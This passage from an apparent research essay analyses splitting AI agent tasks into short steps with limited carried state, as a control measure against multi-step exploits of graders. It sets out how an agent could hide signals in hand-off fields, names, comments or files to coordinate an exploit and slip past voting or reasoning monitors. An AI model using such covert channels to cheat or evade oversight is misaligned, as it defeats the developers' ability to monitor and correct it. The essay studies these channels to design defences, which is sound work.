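The harness can reduce the agent's freedom by filling in some fields itself, because it assigns the parts of the task and can run the tests. The agent then chooses only the condition, but that field alone can carry the two bits that the exploit needs.

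Replacing the four conditions with "finished" and "unfinished" leaves one bit to pass between steps, but that might still be enough for a multi-step exploit. If the harness tells each step which part of the task it is doing, the agent can work out its stage from that and use the bit to signal that an exploit is under way.

The limit also depends on how long the harness keeps the forms. A step receives six bits if each form replaces the last, but if the harness keeps them all, the twentieth step receives 19 forms, or 114 bits.

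These figures measure how much information the form can carry, not how likely an agent is to use that capacity. Most models would probably learn a secret meaning for "unfinished" only if the developer trained them with this form and rewarded every step for the final result.

### When the product is the carried state

A six-bit form helps little if the next step also receives the code.

| What the next step receives | Approximate capacity in bits |
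|---|---|
| One yes/no field | 1 |
| Three fields with four options each | 6 |
| A file and line number, in a project of 1,000 files with 500 lines each | 19 |
| A note of 300 characters | 2,400 |
| A program of 1,500 lines with 40 characters each | 480,000 |

The last two figures are upper limits, because ordinary text and working code can't use every possible combination of characters. A source file can still hold far more information than any sensible form. Because the file is the product, the harness can't withhold it from a step that has to extend or repair it.

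*MemGym* (2026) provides some evidence that memory makes little difference to coding agents' success because they can reread their progress in their files. Memory helped more in conversations and web tasks, where earlier information was harder to recover. Deleting a coding agent's notes may therefore do little to hinder either honest work or an exploit.

A developer can still remove parts of the code that the next step doesn't need. Comments are one candidate, since they helped hacks spread in Hu and colleagues' chains. But removing all comments would also delete honest explanations, including warnings about known faults.

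Another option is to show the agent only how to call a function, not the code inside it. To build the password-reset page, the agent might need to know only that a function takes an email address and reports success or failure. Hiding the code would stop the agent from copying any exploit it contains during that step, but would also stop it from noticing if the function is empty. A separate reviewer would have to read the full code.

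### A million moves with almost no history

The experiment by Meyerson and colleagues shows that very strict limits on the state carried between steps can work well. In Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never rest on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

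Each call gave the model a fixed strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting positions, which the harness passed to the next call. No call included the earlier conversation or any notes.

For each move, the harness collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to contain mistakes. Suppose each answer is correct with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the votes are independent, the probability that the correct answer reaches a lead of *k* votes first is

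*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If *p* is 0.999 and *k* is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The probability of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then about 99.9%. Without voting, an error rate of 0.1% per move would produce about 1,000 mistakes.

The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, and finished without an error. Most moves needed a few votes, but one took 18 rounds.

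### Why software is harder to divide

The positions of 20 disks on three pegs take about 32 bits to describe, more than the six-bit form holds, so the hand-off has room for a mark. But the strategy determines the next move, and the move determines the new positions, so the agent has no free choice about what to pass on. If it changed the positions to leave a mark, its answer would be wrong and would probably be outvoted.

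Voting would offer less protection if several copies of the model left the same mark. In this puzzle, the copies' mistakes were mostly independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found no move that it got wrong both times.

Two correct versions of a software function, such as a password reset, can differ in their names, layout and comments, and an agent could use any of these differences as a mark. The differences also make voting harder, because the experiment counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether different answers are equivalent. But a model that ignores harmless differences in wording would also ignore a mark hidden in them.

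Voting also becomes expensive when each call makes many decisions, because complete answers rarely match. According to their cost formula, if the model gets 1% of moves wrong, solving the whole puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much with 1,000 moves per call as with one. Useful software can easily require hundreds of interdependent decisions.

The disk positions also contain everything about the past that the next call needs, whereas code often doesn't show which alternatives failed or why. In the games that Fox and colleagues used, agents did well with or without the full log when the current board largely explained the puzzle. But in a maze where the agent had to steer two blocks, the log raised the average score from 34.2% to 100%.

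Finally, a software task also needs a plan, which the prompts supplied for the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some important tasks may be hard to divide into such small steps. In early tests on multiplying large numbers, they let agents divide the problem themselves and had other agents vote on the divisions. The results were promising, but the agent that makes the first division has to see the whole problem, so it regains some of the opportunity to plan that the small steps removed.

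### Lost reasons and repeated work

KC and Budathoki measured how much work an agent has to repeat when it takes over from another. They interrupted a coding agent partway through fixing real software bugs and gave each successor the same unfinished files. Some successors received only the files, while others also received notes or the full record. The table gives the median number of events, which include the agent's actions and their results.

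| What the successor received | Qwen: events | Qwen: solved | Devstral: events | Devstral: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% | 175 | 34.3% |
| Files and full record | 41 | 52.5% | 73 | 49.2% |
| Files and free-form notes | 53 | 51.4% | 123 | 43.6% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 | 50.8% | 125 | 44.8% |

Notes saved both models a lot of work. Their effect on success was clear for Devstral, but for Qwen it could have been due to chance. Successors that received only the files had to do the most work when the earlier agent had just responded to a failed test. They couldn't see what the agent had tested, what had failed or why it had changed the code.

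Without the full record, Qwen needed 58 more events. If about half of these were actions, that is roughly 29 actions, or nearly three steps under a cap of ten actions per step. As with tighter caps, the extra honest work could give the agent more reason to cheat.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied what short notes leave out, using 56 small text games with hidden rules, each of which fits into 300 characters. Either one agent played eight rounds and kept its full history, or eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters.

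All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight rounds, most chains had reached the level that a single agent reached after about four. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history.

The length of the note explained only part of the loss. When each agent could read the complete record of earlier rounds before writing a note of the same length, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss on the games where it was largest. The ordinary chain lost more because each agent had only the previous note and its own round, so early agents often left out clues that made sense only alongside later ones.

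For these two models, the next note kept a correct fact 87–89% of the time but added a missing one only 14–15% of the time. If this also holds for exploits, short notes would hinder agents that are still working out a grader's weakness over several steps, but would do much less to stop them from passing on a weakness they have already found.

Some restrictions don't seem to reduce performance. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) deleted all of an agent's earlier reasoning from its context. The average reward on 80 tasks rose from 0.627 to 0.718, while the reward on coding tasks stayed at 0.69. Random deletions also raised the average, so the choice of what to delete may explain only part of the gain. This restriction is attractive because an agent may well write a plan in its reasoning, and the harness could still save that reasoning for a monitor. However, the agent could put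 the plan in a file instead.

Isolation and memory can also work together. *HyMem* (2026) assigns difficult subtasks to separate reasoning processes and stores their main results in memory for later use. Removing the memory system lowered success by 9.0 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark, and by 18.6 points on GAIA. Removing the separate reasoning lowered it by 5.0 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 18.6 on GAIA. Separating detailed reasoning and keeping a record to connect the results therefore both helped with legitimate tasks.

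### Subgoals and shorter tasks in training

Developers also divide tasks because it makes agents easier to train. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks that had the same rules and required the same kind of reasoning but took different numbers of actions. Increasing the number of actions was enough to make training unstable, partly because it was harder to tell which actions had led to success. Subgoals helped, as did letting the agent combine several actions into one.

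*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rewarded agents for reaching milestones during web tasks. Together with other changes to training, this raised the success rate of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, from 6.4% to 43.0%. Rewarding milestones can therefore greatly improve honest performance, but it doesn't by itself shorten the optimisation horizon.

Training an agent on short tasks may not keep its plans short either. Kim and colleagues found that models trained this way often did better on longer versions of the tasks. But in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model trained on four-step tasks completed all of them, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks.

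Tasks that require an agent to recover from mistakes may be especially hard to divide. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that training on longer runs made agents more persistent, which helped when they had to recover. On simpler tasks, that persistence led some agents to keep changing a working solution until they broke it. A cap on each step could prevent some of that damage, but it could also interrupt a recovery just after the agent learns what went wrong.
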